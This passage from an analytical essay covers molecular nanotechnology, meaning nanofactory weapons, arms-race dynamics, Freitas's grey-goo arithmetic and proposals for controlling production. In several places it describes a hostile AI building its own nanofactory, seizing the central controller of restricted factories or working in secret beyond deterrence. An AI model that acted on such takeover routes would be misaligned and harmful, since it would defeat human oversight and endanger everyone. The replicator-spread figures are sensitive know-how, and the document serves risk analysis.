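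One way to speed up the work is to do fewer experiments. The supplement argues that a very intelligent AI could learn more from existing data, as Einstein did when he accounted for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit years before astronomers could test general relativity on new observations. The comparison is not close, because Einstein was looking for a simple law, whereas an engineer of molecular machines already has the laws and uses experiments to find out what is too hard to calculate. In the project that Aspuru-Guzik describes, the agent also chose measurements in a simulation that replayed old data. It reached the best reaction conditions at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order, which is a useful saving but only about a factor of two.

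Running experiments in parallel could help much more. In the earlier example of a protein machine with ten new parts, an AI could order 30 versions of each part, or 300 designs in all, for about a 97% chance that every part had at least one working version. It would then have to find out which versions worked, and whether they worked together. But parallel tests cannot shorten the process when each generation of machines has to build the next. Five generations, each needing ten rounds of tests at three days a round, would take 150 days however many tests the AI ran at once.

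The AI could also make each experiment faster. The supplement suggests engineering a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that the AI would not have to wait for people to carry out its instructions, although developing the bacterium would take experiments too. It also cites the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years because researchers kept finding better methods and equipment. But the project still took 13 years, only two fewer than planned.

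Still, better tools might speed up this work more than they did genetics, because APM would produce laboratory equipment as well as finished goods. If molecular machines could perform and check reactions at anything like the speeds Drexler calculated, tests that took the first generation months might take later generations hours. Most of the waiting would then come at the beginning, while the AI still depended on ordinary laboratories and the people who staffed or supplied them.

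## The kinds of weapon, and their effect on war between states

Whoever first had APM, with or without help from AI, could use it to make several very different kinds of weapon. Writers call all of them nanotechnology weapons, a name they also use for weapons that do not need APM.

### Four kinds of weapon

| Kind | What it needs from APM | Who could make it | Largest plausible target |
|---|---|---|---|
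| Existing weapons that contain nanomaterials | Nothing | Any country with a modern arms industry | The same as without the nanomaterials |
| Ordinary weapons that nanofactories make in bulk | A general nanofactory, with energy and raw material | Advanced states at first, then anyone with an unrestricted factory | A state; humanity only through a world war |
| Microscopic devices that harm people but cannot copy themselves | A nanofactory, and tiny machines that work outdoors | States at first, then perhaps small groups with a factory and a finished design | A city, or a state if the maker had enough of them |
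| Replicators | A complete self-copying machine that survives outdoors | Anyone who could solve a very hard design problem and would accept the danger to themselves | Humanity, if nothing stopped their spread |

The only nanotechnology weapons that exist today are those that use nanomaterials. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), Altmann, a physicist who works on disarmament, reported that the US Department of Defense had $243 million of the National Nanotechnology Initiative's $770 million budget for 2003. He expected lighter vehicles, smaller electronics and more precise projectiles, but no marked change in nuclear weapons. These improvements could help an army win a battle, but would not allow destruction on a new scale. Kosal writes in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the new class of weapons that some people expect to alter geopolitics "remains to be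 realized".

A nanofactory could make aircraft, missiles and armed robots much like today's, but more cheaply, from stronger materials and in far greater numbers. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder point out that a fully automated factory could be used without any skill. They estimate that it would use about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product. A one-tonne weapon would therefore take about as much electricity as 20 American homes use in a year, which a small group could probably obtain. A thousand such weapons would take as much electricity as 20,000 homes use in a year, and that consumption would be much harder to hide.

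Microscopic devices would need less material but would be harder to design. Phoenix and Treder think that robots lighter than a gram might have trouble moving and could not carry much. They also expect most of the work of developing a "smart" weapon to go into its control software. They guess that a briefcase of small weapons could kill a large share of an unprotected crowd in a stadium, but they knew of no detailed published study. They also say that mass production could let many groups, and even individuals, destroy all unprotected humans. That is a much bigger claim, because devices that cannot copy themselves do harm only in proportion to the number made and released. To kill nearly everyone, an attacker would have to reach people in every country, and the chapter does not explain how.

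Replicators would keep multiplying after release, so a small number could in theory threaten everyone. An engineered microbe would also multiply, but making one requires biotechnology rather than APM.

### Why Drexler came to worry less about grey goo

Grey goo was a natural fear while Drexler still expected manufacturing to rely on tiny self-copying machines, but a nanofactory does not need them. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" and wished people would instead imagine a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet, about as mobile as a desktop printer.

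Physical law allows a runaway replicator, but Drexler saw no incentive for anyone to do the difficult engineering it would take. Phoenix and Treder write that a replicator would have to survive in the open, move around, find raw materials, turn them into parts and power, and carry a full blueprint of itself. A factory has almost none of these abilities, so they conclude that nobody would make a replicator by accident.

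Drexler's chief concern was now what people would choose to do with atomically precise manufacturing while competing for wealth and power. He quotes a newspaper report in which he calls powerful non-replicating weapons "a far more serious danger" than grey goo. Phoenix ranked the dangers the same way in *Worse Than Gray Goo* (The Kurzweil Library, 2004), arguing that such weapons would destroy things much faster and that governments could control them, which would make their use easier to justify.

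Drexler had a reason to play down grey goo, since he thought fear of it had held back research. But Gubrud, who did not have that motive, had already reached a similar conclusion in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He argued that a self-copying weapon that kills people would endanger its makers, would probably be easy to defend against, and would be useless against an enemy whose machines did the fighting.

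These arguments are about what a government would want. An AI whose goals conflicted with human survival, or a sect that wanted to end the world, might not care whether it could call a weapon off. In an interview with Open Philanthropy (2014), Phoenix was most concerned about the rapid manufacture of new weapons, but still thought it likely that someone would eventually try to make grey goo.

### How fast production could lead to war

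Building nuclear weapons takes years of expensive work, so other governments can usually tell who is trying. Phoenix and Treder think nanofactories would be much easier to hide. Someone could smuggle a small one more easily than a stick of gum, then use it to build larger ones. Even an accurate count of a rival's weapons would soon be out of date. Gubrud warns of "virtual" arsenals of weapons that a country might have designed but not yet made.

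Starting late could also be very costly. While factories are still copying themselves, each replication time that one side loses puts it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. If two countries begin with equal factories, and one starts a time d after the other, the leader's advantage is

2^(d/T)

where T is the replication time. The table gives the result for Gubrud's fastest case, for the figure in *Nanosystems*, and for a three-day replication time, which is close to what Phoenix and Treder suggest if the factories also have to build their own power supply and chemical plants.

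| Replication time | One hour late | One day late | One week late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | Resources run out first | Resources run out first |
| 10,000 seconds | 1.3 to 1 | 400 to 1 | Resources run out first |
| 3 days | 1.01 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

A one-kilogram factory that doubled its mass every 15 minutes would outweigh the Earth in less than 21 hours, so the doubling would have to stop long before then. Electricity would probably be the first limit. At 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a country that gave its factories the output of 100 large power stations could make 12,000 tonnes of weapons a day, about the weight of 200 tanks. That rate is alarming but steady, so a rival with as much electricity that started a day late would soon match it and stay only one day's output behind.

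The leader's relative advantage would therefore be greatest at first and then shrink, which would tempt it to attack early. Phoenix and Treder add that if every government expected the first country with nanofactories to disarm the rest, a country that got them and had not been attacked would know it was first. Since it would also know its lead was temporary, it would have a strong reason to attack at once. This depends on governments believing the argument. Phoenix and Treder ask for careful scrutiny of it because, even if it is wrong, people's belief in it could cause the attacks it predicts.

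Gubrud also expects danger between countries with equal forces. At sea and in space, where neither side owns the territory, large numbers of small weapons from both sides would mix. As their numbers grew, opposing weapons would be closer together and could hit each other sooner. A side that attacked everywhere at the same moment could destroy much of the other's force before the other side could respond. Even an automatic counterattack would start slightly later, because the warning could travel no faster than light.

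Altmann reaches a similar conclusion in his 2005 study, which leaves molecular manufacturing aside and considers armed robots that act on their own, including very small ones. Two such forces at close range would have to react very quickly, and either might mistake an accident or a routine movement for an attack. A country that found tiny robots on its territory would struggle to tell whether they were there to spy or to strike. Altmann saw no sign that defence would have the advantage. This part of the case is stronger than the rest because it depends only on better robots and computers, but for the same reason it provides little evidence about APM.

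APM might also remove some of the reasons countries have for staying at peace. Phoenix and Treder expect that countries able to make nearly everything at home would trade less, and so have less to lose by fighting each other. A victor could rebuild quickly, and an attacker could send robots instead of soldiers.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter an attack?

For decades, nuclear-armed states have avoided all-out war with each other largely because the victim of an attack could destroy the attacker in return. Gubrud describes several ways APM could weaken the threat of retaliation. A country could dig deep shelters for its whole population and build interceptors in enormous numbers. Tiny machines might disable a rival's weapons before a war began. Dense networks of sensors could find missile submarines, which have been the hardest nuclear weapons to destroy because they can hide in the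 ocean.

An attack meant to disarm a nuclear power would have to work almost perfectly. If the victim has 400 warheads and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, there is a 98% chance that at least one gets through. Raising the success rate to 99.9% still leaves a 33% chance, and few leaders would risk losing a city on those odds. Sabotage might do better if all the warheads shared a weakness, but the attacker could not test that without giving itself away.

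Gubrud accepted much of this. He thought nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined, and doubted that politicians would have the nerve to attack a large arsenal even then. A country that fell behind could also hide its warheads better or build more of them. The world had made about 125,000 since 1945, and he thought the United States could build hundreds of thousands more with ordinary technology. This might preserve deterrence, but a war that started anyway would be far worse.

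Umbrello and Baum expect APM to have nearly the opposite effect. They observe that most states now want precise weapons that kill fewer bystanders. If APM made such weapons cheap, Russia and the United States might feel able to give up their nuclear weapons, which would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Umbrello and Baum admit that states would also be more likely to use the precise weapons. The two forecasts depend on how much governments fear a disarming attack. A government that expected one would want to keep its nuclear weapons, however good its other weapons were.

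### If several countries advance together

Umbrello and Baum also argue that an arms race is not inevitable. Of roughly 200 countries, only ten have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those raced each other without limit. This shows that governments can decline to build a weapon, but the need for rare materials and large plants has also kept many countries from trying to build nuclear ones. If nanofactories were as cheap and easy to copy as proponents expect, cost would hold back far fewer countries.

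Gubrud thinks the most likely outcome is that no country gets far enough ahead to disarm the others. Many countries already do the research that could lead to APM, and getting there much earlier than everyone else would be very expensive, so the leader would be ahead by a few years at most. Phoenix and Treder are less sure, and think that even a few months could be decisive. A two-year lead would be harmless if the leader needed ten years to build a decisive force, but not if it needed two weeks.

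If countries advanced together, the danger that Gubrud sees in mixed forces at sea and in space would remain. Advancing together could also mean a race among more countries than the Cold War's two main players. Treaties might keep arsenals small, but a country that expected its rivals to cheat would still want to be ready to build weapons quickly.

Umbrello and Baum worry more about terrorists and rogue states than about war between major powers. Altmann thought terrorists were unlikely to develop advanced weapons themselves, but expected some to obtain weapons that richer countries had developed. A nanofactory would make this problem worse if it could copy both the weapon and itself.

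### What changes when AI speeds up weapons development

Phoenix and Treder expected a nanofactory to produce a prototype within hours of its design, at no greater cost per copy than in mass production. Designing the weapon, and above all writing its software, would then take the most time. AI could do much of that work, which would leave testing as the main delay. Governments in an arms race might skip some of the testing. Nobody would then know how well the new weapons worked, which could make leaders more cautious or more afraid of waiting.

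AI's effect on a country's lead depends on who has it. Suppose developing APM weapons takes ten years, and one country starts a year before its rival. If AI makes both programmes 3.3 times as fast, as in the earlier example where it did not speed up experiments, the lead shrinks to less than four months. That could still be long enough to build a large arsenal. If only the late starter has the AI, it finishes in about three years, roughly six years ahead of the country that started first. Gubrud's expectation that the major powers would advance together is therefore much less reliable if one of them has far better AI.

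Gubrud also thought the order of inventions mattered. If APM came first, governments would have some time to understand it before AI sped everything up. In the worst case, advanced AI would already exist when APM arrived, because the step from a breakthrough to full-scale production might then be too quick to control. AI has so far advanced much faster than mechanosynthesis, so that order now looks more likely.

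Gubrud also pointed out that tired, reluctant or mistaken people had limited the pace of the Cold War arms race. An automated arms industry would not have those limits, and a leader could order an automated army to attack without anyone refusing. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways in which using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons could also raise the risk of escalation.

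None of this strictly requires APM. Gubrud noted that if AI could run every mine, factory and power station, ordinary industry could also copy itself, though probably much more slowly than nanofactories would. Countries could then face many of the same pressures to build early and strike first, even without nanofactories.

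## Machines that copy themselves, and the limits on their spread

Of all these weapons, only replicators could threaten everyone on Earth from a small beginning. Drexler warned in 1986 that tough, omnivorous replicators could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Robert Freitas made the most detailed attempt to check that warning with numbers in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He calculated how fast replicators could turn the living world into copies of themselves, which he called ecophagy, and concluded that people would have enough warning to stop them. Much of his arithmetic is still useful, but it supports that conclusion less well than he thought.

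### Growth without limits

If every machine in a population keeps building more machines, the total mass grows exponentially:

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

Here M₀ is the starting mass, M(t) is the mass after time t, τ is the replication time and e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that each new part starts work before the rest of its machine is complete, so the mass doubles every 0.69τ. If new machines started work only when complete, the mass would double every τ.

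Freitas guesses that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. Two of Drexler's arms, each performing a million operations a second, could place that many atoms one at a time in 35 seconds, but Freitas allows 100 seconds. He puts the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, of which 23% is carbon. Since carbon would be the replicators' main ingredient, he takes the mass of that carbon, about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, as their largest possible total mass.

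To reach that mass from a single machine, the population would have to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³². The natural logarithm of that number is about 76, so the growth would take 76 × 100 = 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

This is a mathematical limit rather than a forecast. Freitas expects each kilogram of new machinery to require about 100 megajoules (MJ) of energy, and burning a kilogram of wood releases about 19 MJ. A replicator that copied itself every 100 seconds would therefore have to burn about five times its own weight in wood for each copy, and take in about another four times its weight to get enough carbon.

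### Wind, scarce elements and regrowth

Machines this small could not fly much faster than the wind, which averages about 10 metres per second. From one starting point, they would need nearly a month to reach the other side of the world. Releasing them from 10,000 evenly spaced points would cut the time to about six hours, because it falls with the square root of the number of starting points. Distance would therefore slow an accident much more than a planned attack.

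Scarce elements could also slow the copying. The published designs that Freitas examined contain 4–8% sulphur, compared with 0.2% in the human body. Replicators built that way might take up to 41 times as long to gather what they needed, so two hours of gathering could become about three and a half days. A different choice of materials might avoid most of the delay.

Living things also grow back. Freitas estimates that replicators would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to outpace regrowth, so this limit matters only if they spread very slowly.

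### The heat limit

Freitas thought waste heat was a much more serious obstacle. His calculation goes like this:

1. Earth absorbs sunlight and gives the energy off again as infrared radiation. In his simplified model, which ignores the greenhouse effect, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight keep the surface at 281 K, or about 8°C.
2. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. At 300 K (27°C) it would give off an extra 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, so replicators could release that much heat without making the world any hotter than 300 K.
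3. A kilogram of replicators that builds another kilogram every 100 seconds, at a cost of 100 MJ, gives off a megawatt, as much as several hundred electric kettles.
4. The population therefore reaches the heat limit at about 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, or 50 million tonnes. This is only 0.001% of the mass of all living things, and ideal growth would get there in less than two hours.
5. After that, the replicators cannot release heat any faster, so they can only add mass at a constant rate. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas calculates that the rest of the conversion would take about seven months.

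The choice of 300 K is arbitrary. Replicators could work faster if they tolerated more heat, although above 373 K their food would boil. They would have to work more slowly to avoid detection, and Freitas estimates that a spread slow enough to raise temperatures by only 4°C would take about 20 months.

His two headline figures cover different periods. The seven months cover all the growth after the heat limit takes effect, while the 20 months cover only the final doubling. Measured in the same way as the seven months, the slower spread would take about three years.

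A larger problem makes both figures too long. Freitas defines the 100 MJ as the energy needed to make each kilogram of finished machinery, but he multiplies it by the mass of all living things, which is more than four times the mass of the finished machines. His total comes to about 10²⁴ joules, although by his own estimate the entire living world would release only about 10²³ joules if it burned. Counting only the mass of the machines cuts seven months to less than four weeks. The table gives the time from when the heat limit takes effect until the conversion is complete.

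| Warming allowed | Freitas's method | Machines only, at 100 MJ/kg | Machines only, at 10 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C | About 3 years | 4 months | 13 days |
| 19°C (300 K) | 7 months | 26 days | 2.6 days |
| 92°C (water boils) | 1 month | 3.6 days | 9 hours |

### How efficient could a replicator be?

The last column matters because 100 MJ/kg may be far too high. Drexler gave that figure for machinery whose designers were not trying to save energy. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a critique posted to a mailing list soon after Freitas's paper appeared, Finney (2000) pointed out that anyone designing a stealthy replicator would try to save energy. Plants use less, about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

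Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, defended the higher figure in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He argued that early replicators would be less efficient than living things, which have had billions of years to improve. He also knew of no evidence that a replicator could be both efficient and fast.

Bacteria come close to providing that evidence. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, report that a wide variety of single-celled organisms use about 10 MJ to produce each kilogram of new material when energy is scarce. For *E. coli* growing at full speed in rich broth, figures in England (2012), *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, work out at about 5 MJ per kilogram of dry mass. A figure of 10 MJ/kg is therefore clearly plausible, although the broth supplies many ready-made parts and bacteria do not build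 in diamond.

Drexler thought that 0.1 MJ/kg might be possible in theory, but this is much harder to believe for a machine that copies itself in minutes. England derived a minimum amount of heat that any replicator must give off, which rises if the replicator copies itself faster or if its parts last longer. *E. coli* gives off less than three times its own minimum, so even a perfect version could not get near 0.1 MJ/kg at the same speed. Machines made of other materials would have different minimums, but durability would still raise them. England calculated that copying a DNA molecule at the speed of a particular self-copying RNA would give off at least 16 kilocalories of heat per mole, compared with 7 for the RNA, because DNA lasts millions of times longer.

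### Replicators in the air and on the seabed

Freitas also considered replicators that would multiply away from land before harming life there. An airborne kind would take carbon from the air and run on sunlight, like the "diamondoid bacteria" in *AGI Ruin*. It would have to be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which Freitas thought very difficult but possible in theory.

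Smaller machines would copy themselves faster, because they have more surface relative to their mass for collecting carbon and light. But they would also need shielding from ultraviolet radiation, which adds bulk. Freitas estimates that the best compromise would be about half a micrometre across and would copy itself in about 46 minutes. If wind did not limit their spread, the descendants of one such machine would shade 1% of the Earth after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days. Existing instruments would first detect the dimming about three and a half hours before near-total darkness. The machines' own shade would then end the exponential growth.

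Freitas proposes a fleet of defensive machines, weighing 88,000 tonnes in all, that would pull fine nets through the entire atmosphere. One sweep would take about 24 hours, much longer than the warning. He suggests that better dust monitors could detect the self-copying machines at less than a hundred-millionth of their final total mass, which would extend the warning to about 14 hours. He also notes that the defenders could catch up once exponential growth had stopped, but the sky would already be dark by then.

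In the same discussion, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, doubted that military replicators would wait passively for the nets. He also objected to Freitas's assumption that a single chemical bond broken by radiation would disable a machine. That assumption is cautious when the aim is to show that a machine could work, but it risks understating how fast the machine could spread, because a tougher machine would need less shielding and could be smaller and faster.

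At the seabed, dissolved carbon dioxide and methane trapped in sediment contain more carbon than all living things. Assuming a replication time of 1,000 seconds, Freitas calculates that replicators there would noticeably warm the water above them by the time they weighed 20,000 tonnes in total, when they would have used less than a billionth of the available carbon. Machines that copy themselves more slowly give off less heat per tonne, so with a replication time of ten days they could reach about 17 million tonnes before warming the water as much. Detecting the warming would also require thermometers all over the ocean floor.

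Freitas's rock-dwelling replicators would be slower still. They would run on sunlight and take at least 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things.

### The case for early detection

Freitas argues that fast replicators would give themselves away by their heat, while slow ones would leave time for people to find them by sampling soil, water and air. He made three recommendations:

- Governments should immediately agree an international moratorium on building artificial replicators that can forage for themselves. Computer simulations and ordinary biology would be exempt.
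- Satellites should watch the whole of the Earth's surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots.
- Researchers should start a long-term programme to develop countermeasures, including ways for defensive machines to tell friend from foe.

Yudkowsky opposed the call for a moratorium because he feared it would draw attention to the field and lead to a ban on all nanotechnology. He preferred voluntary guidelines. In their later book, Freitas and Merkle still wanted to ban the most dangerous replicators but permit safer manufacturing systems, such as factories that need no free-living machines.

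Freitas also imagined a more ambitious patrol, in which 10²¹ microscopic machines would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Together they would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts. Finney replied that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, whereas Freitas assumed that the replicators it was meant to catch would be less efficient than plants. Bradbury answered that monitoring could begin with existing instruments that measure heat and gases, and become more sophisticated as the threat did.

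Detecting a threat also doesn't guarantee that it can be stopped. McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, gave AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as examples of problems that early detection often fails to contain. Freitas thought defenders would usually have the advantage because destroying a machine takes less effort than building one, but his argument relies on defenders having large numbers of machines ready in advance.

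### How much would replicators have to consume to kill people?

People would certainly notice replicators consuming the whole biosphere. A rise of 4°C in 20 months would be about 90 times as fast as today's human-caused warming, which *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster 2026) puts at 0.27°C per decade. Finney thought the stealthy 20-month scenario absurd because people would notice when New York disappeared.

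But replicators could kill everyone without consuming the biosphere. McCluskey suggested that they might turn a tenth of the living matter they reach into copies and merely disable the rest, which would spread the destruction about ten times as fast for the same heat. Human bodies contain only about 0.01% of the carbon in living things, so an attack aimed at people could use far less living matter. By the time Freitas's heat limit first takes effect, there would already be 50 million tonnes of replicators, or about 6 kg for every person alive. The limit might delay the loss of most of the world's forests by a few weeks, but it would come too late to protect people.

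Heat might not give useful warning either. If replication took ten days instead of 100 seconds, a single machine could still multiply into 50 million tonnes of replicators in less than two years. At 100 MJ/kg, they would then give off about 6 × 10¹² watts, roughly half of humanity's energy use in 1998 as estimated by Freitas in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999). In his model of the Earth, that would warm the surface by about two thousandths of a degree. Satellites might still detect hot spots if the machines gathered in a few places, but if they spread out, probably only direct sampling would find them.

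Freitas recognised part of this problem. In his scenario of a deliberate attack, replicators multiply as quietly as possible, then stop copying themselves and start destroying things. He admits that defenders would lose most of their advantages at that point, so he wants them to find the replicators while they are still multiplying. His reassuring conclusion about such an attack depends on a worldwide sampling system that nobody has built.

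### Copying errors at room temperature

Freitas later suggested a different limit, which could matter more than heat. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship" of the Existential Ecophagic Risk*, an undated document for the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, he writes that building with diamond looked extremely reliable in his simulations at about 80 K. But at room temperature, several steps might go wrong in ways that a machine could not repair. A nanofactory could refrigerate the part where the chemistry happens, but a microscopic replicator operating outdoors would have no room for refrigeration or for checking every step. He asked for $30,000 to study the question.

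A small change in the error rate could decide whether such a replicator spread at all. Suppose it builds each copy by placing 70 million atoms one at a time, any mistake ruins the copy, and it can discard failed copies and try again every 100 seconds. With one error in 100 million steps, half the copies would work and the population would double in about three minutes. With one error in 10 million, one copy in 1,100 would work and doubling would take about 21 hours. With one error in a million, about one in 10³⁰ would work, and the population would never grow.

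Drexler's estimated rate of one error in a trillion would easily be low enough. Experimenters are nowhere near any of these rates. CBN Nano's carbon transfers failed about 7% of the time at 4 K. A replicator that could tolerate or repair some mistakes, as cells do, could work at a higher error rate, but it would be more complicated to design.

### Why bacteria have not consumed everything

Bacteria already copy themselves at ordinary temperatures, and Bradbury found it reassuring that no single species has taken over the world. Copying speed does not limit their spread. If *E. coli* kept up the 20-minute doubling time it reaches in rich broth, one cell's descendants would weigh as much as all the bacteria on Earth after about 32 hours. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* gives that weight as about 200 billion tonnes, including other simple cells.

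Bacteria grow much more slowly outside the laboratory. In *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018) compared the mutations bacteria collect per year in nature with those they collect per generation in the laboratory, and estimated that wild *E. coli* doubles about every 15 hours, give or take eight. Even at that pace, one cell's descendants would weigh as much as all the bacteria on Earth in about two months if none of them died. In reality, they run out of food, other microbes compete with them, and viruses and predators kill them.

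To take over, a replicator has to copy itself quickly, find food nearly everywhere and survive long enough to use it. No known organism can eat every kind of living thing, but Freitas assumes that his replicator could.

An artificial replicator might not face the natural enemies that kill ordinary bacteria. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, discuss mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that life uses. Viruses called phages are the most common cause of bacterial death, but they could not reproduce inside a mirror bacterium, and predators would struggle to digest one. Mirror bacteria would find less food they could use, so they would probably grow more slowly than ordinary bacteria, but they might still spread widely because so few of them would be killed. Cooper and Sweere consider the danger serious enough that nobody should make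 them. A diamondoid replicator might escape natural enemies in the same way, though it would have to get food by other means.

A species can also be a catastrophe for people without taking over the biosphere. The bacterium that causes plague killed perhaps a third of Europe's population in the 14th century.

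## Preventing the weapons from being built

Robert Freitas's proposed moratorium covers only replicators that forage for themselves, so adopting it would mean giving up very little if useful manufacturing doesn't need them. In their 2004 paper "Safe exponential manufacturing", Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the small non-profit Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that it doesn't. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) reproduces the paper's abstract.

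### Factories limited to approved products

Phoenix and Drexler point out that a productive factory has no need to move about, live off natural resources or change through small mutations. According to the Foresight Institute, a machine that came loose from such a factory would stop working, like a light bulb out of its socket. Governments could therefore ban anything resembling a dangerous replicator and still have nanofactories.

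This is a good answer to the fear of an accident, but it does not stop someone from deliberately building a replicator or using a nanofactory to make ordinary weapons.

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, had already proposed preventing those weapons by restricting every nanofactory to approved products. The simplest version would have a fixed list of designs built in, but they preferred a factory permanently connected to a central controller. The factory would request permission for every job, check that the design carried a valid cryptographic signature, and permanently disable itself if disconnected. It could copy itself freely, because each copy would have the same restrictions.

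Inventors would work with ready-made blocks, each about 1,000 atoms along a side. A block might contain a motor or a computer, but never the machinery for mechanosynthesis, so nobody could combine the blocks into a new kind of nanofactory. Phoenix and Treder thought even children could safely design robots this way. Software would approve most simple designs, and people would examine the riskier ones.

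They believed the controls could be "virtually unbreakable". The controls would need to be, because anyone who got round them once could make an unrestricted factory and hand out copies. If there were a million restricted factories, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of someone defeating its controls, there would be a 63% chance of at least one failure in the first year.

Drexler favoured a narrower range of products, which developers could carefully widen over time. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he says that altering a well-designed restricted factory by hand would be very hard without already having tools as capable as an unrestricted one. That should help stop thieves and hobbyists. But he also calls ensuring that people build only safe factories mainly an institutional problem, and a government that runs the controller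 can approve weapons for itself.

A second, independent project is harder to deal with. Phoenix and Treder warn that it would be easier and more dangerous than the first, so they want the first nanofactory to be widely available so that others have less reason to build their own. That might satisfy people who want cheap goods, but not a government that wants weapons its rivals cannot veto.

The scheme offers even less protection against a hostile AI. In *AGI Ruin*, the AI builds its own nanofactory from proteins, so it doesn't need to defeat anyone else's controls. If restricted factories were already common, an AI that took over the central controller might be able to use all of them at once. Product limits are therefore most useful against small groups who could buy a nanofactory but not develop one.

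### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute has tried to influence developers before there is anything to regulate. Its guidelines began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) presents the sixth draft. The guidelines are modelled on the rules that the US National Institutes of Health issued in the 1970s for recombinant DNA research, which privately funded laboratories also followed, although they did not have to.

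The 2004 version, which Drexler reviewed, consists of three scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate themselves from 0 to 5 on each item. Under this version, researchers should design manufacturing systems without self-replicating machines. Companies should encrypt the instructions for their devices and keep records that let investigators trace what each device made. If anyone builds a replicator, it should depend on something nature does not supply, such as an unusual fuel or instructions sent from outside. It should also store its plans in a code that any copying error would make unreadable, so it could not evolve. Governments should arrange cheaper insurance for developers who comply, and deny those who do not comply access to funding, designs and partners.

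These are sensible precautions against accidents and carelessness. But a developer who scores zero faces no consequences unless a government or an insurer acts on the score. A secret military programme needs neither insurance nor outside partners, and an AI working in secret would not complete the assessment. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls. The guidelines also had trouble winning support from the organisations they were meant for, partly because they discussed long-term risks and possible regulation so openly.

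In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, replied that a total ban would fail, and that it would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might develop defences. He quotes the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who recalls that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that German missiles later fell on London. The example is weak, since nearly seventy years separated the two events and the ban did not stop the British government from doing its own research. The argument that irresponsible groups would not obey a ban is stronger. Jacobstein notes that if a ban were 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% could still develop the technology.

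### What the weapons conventions cover

Two treaties already ban whole classes of weapon by their purpose, including weapons not yet invented. The Biological Weapons Convention covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins, however they are made, unless they are for peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that harm through their "chemical action on life processes". Altmann thought that both would apply to many new weapons, but that lawyers could dispute whether they cover machines. He suggested that member states agree on interpretations to remove the doubt.

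| Weapon | Covered already? | What Altmann would add |
|---|---|---|
| A new microbe or toxin, even if an AI designed it | Yes, by the biological convention | A system of inspections |
| A device smaller than a cell that damages it mechanically, electrically or with heat | Doubtful, because the damage may not be "chemical action" | Agreement that any damage at this scale counts as chemical |
| A microscopic machine, partly or wholly artificial, that can enter the body | Doubtful, because it may not be a biological agent | Agreement that the biological convention includes it |
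| Airborne replicators that block sunlight | Probably not | A separate ban on nearly all small mobile machines, including those in the air |
| Drones, missiles and guns from a nanofactory | No | Separate limits on each type |

Existing law best covers the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where an AI releases an engineered disease. Despite their name, the "diamondoid bacteria" of *AGI Ruin* fall into one of the gaps in that law, though Altmann's interpretation would cover them because they hide in people's bodies.

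States can break a treaty even when it covers these weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and Altmann thought their methods would be good enough for new agents. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and talks on how to check compliance collapsed in 2001. Jacobstein says that states were violating it on a massive scale almost from the start. Both conventions also require governments to outlaw the weapons at home, which gives police a reason to investigate a small group trying to build them, but the threat of prosecution would do little to deter an AI that expected to win.

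Neither convention covers the nanofactory. Jacobstein thinks it would be wrong to add it, because it is a general means of production, closer to the chemical industry than to chemical weapons. If it is left out, the machine that makes the danger possible would be legal nearly everywhere until someone used it to make something illegal.

### Altmann's limits on what inspectors can see

Altmann's 2005 study is the most detailed plan for controlling military nanotechnology before armies adopt it. He left APM aside, but many of his limits would apply to its products. He made recommendations in seven areas:

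- **Sensors:** a ban on self-contained sensors smaller than 3–5 centimetres.
- **Conventional weapons:** a ban on firearms and ammunition without metal, and on missiles shorter than 20–50 centimetres.
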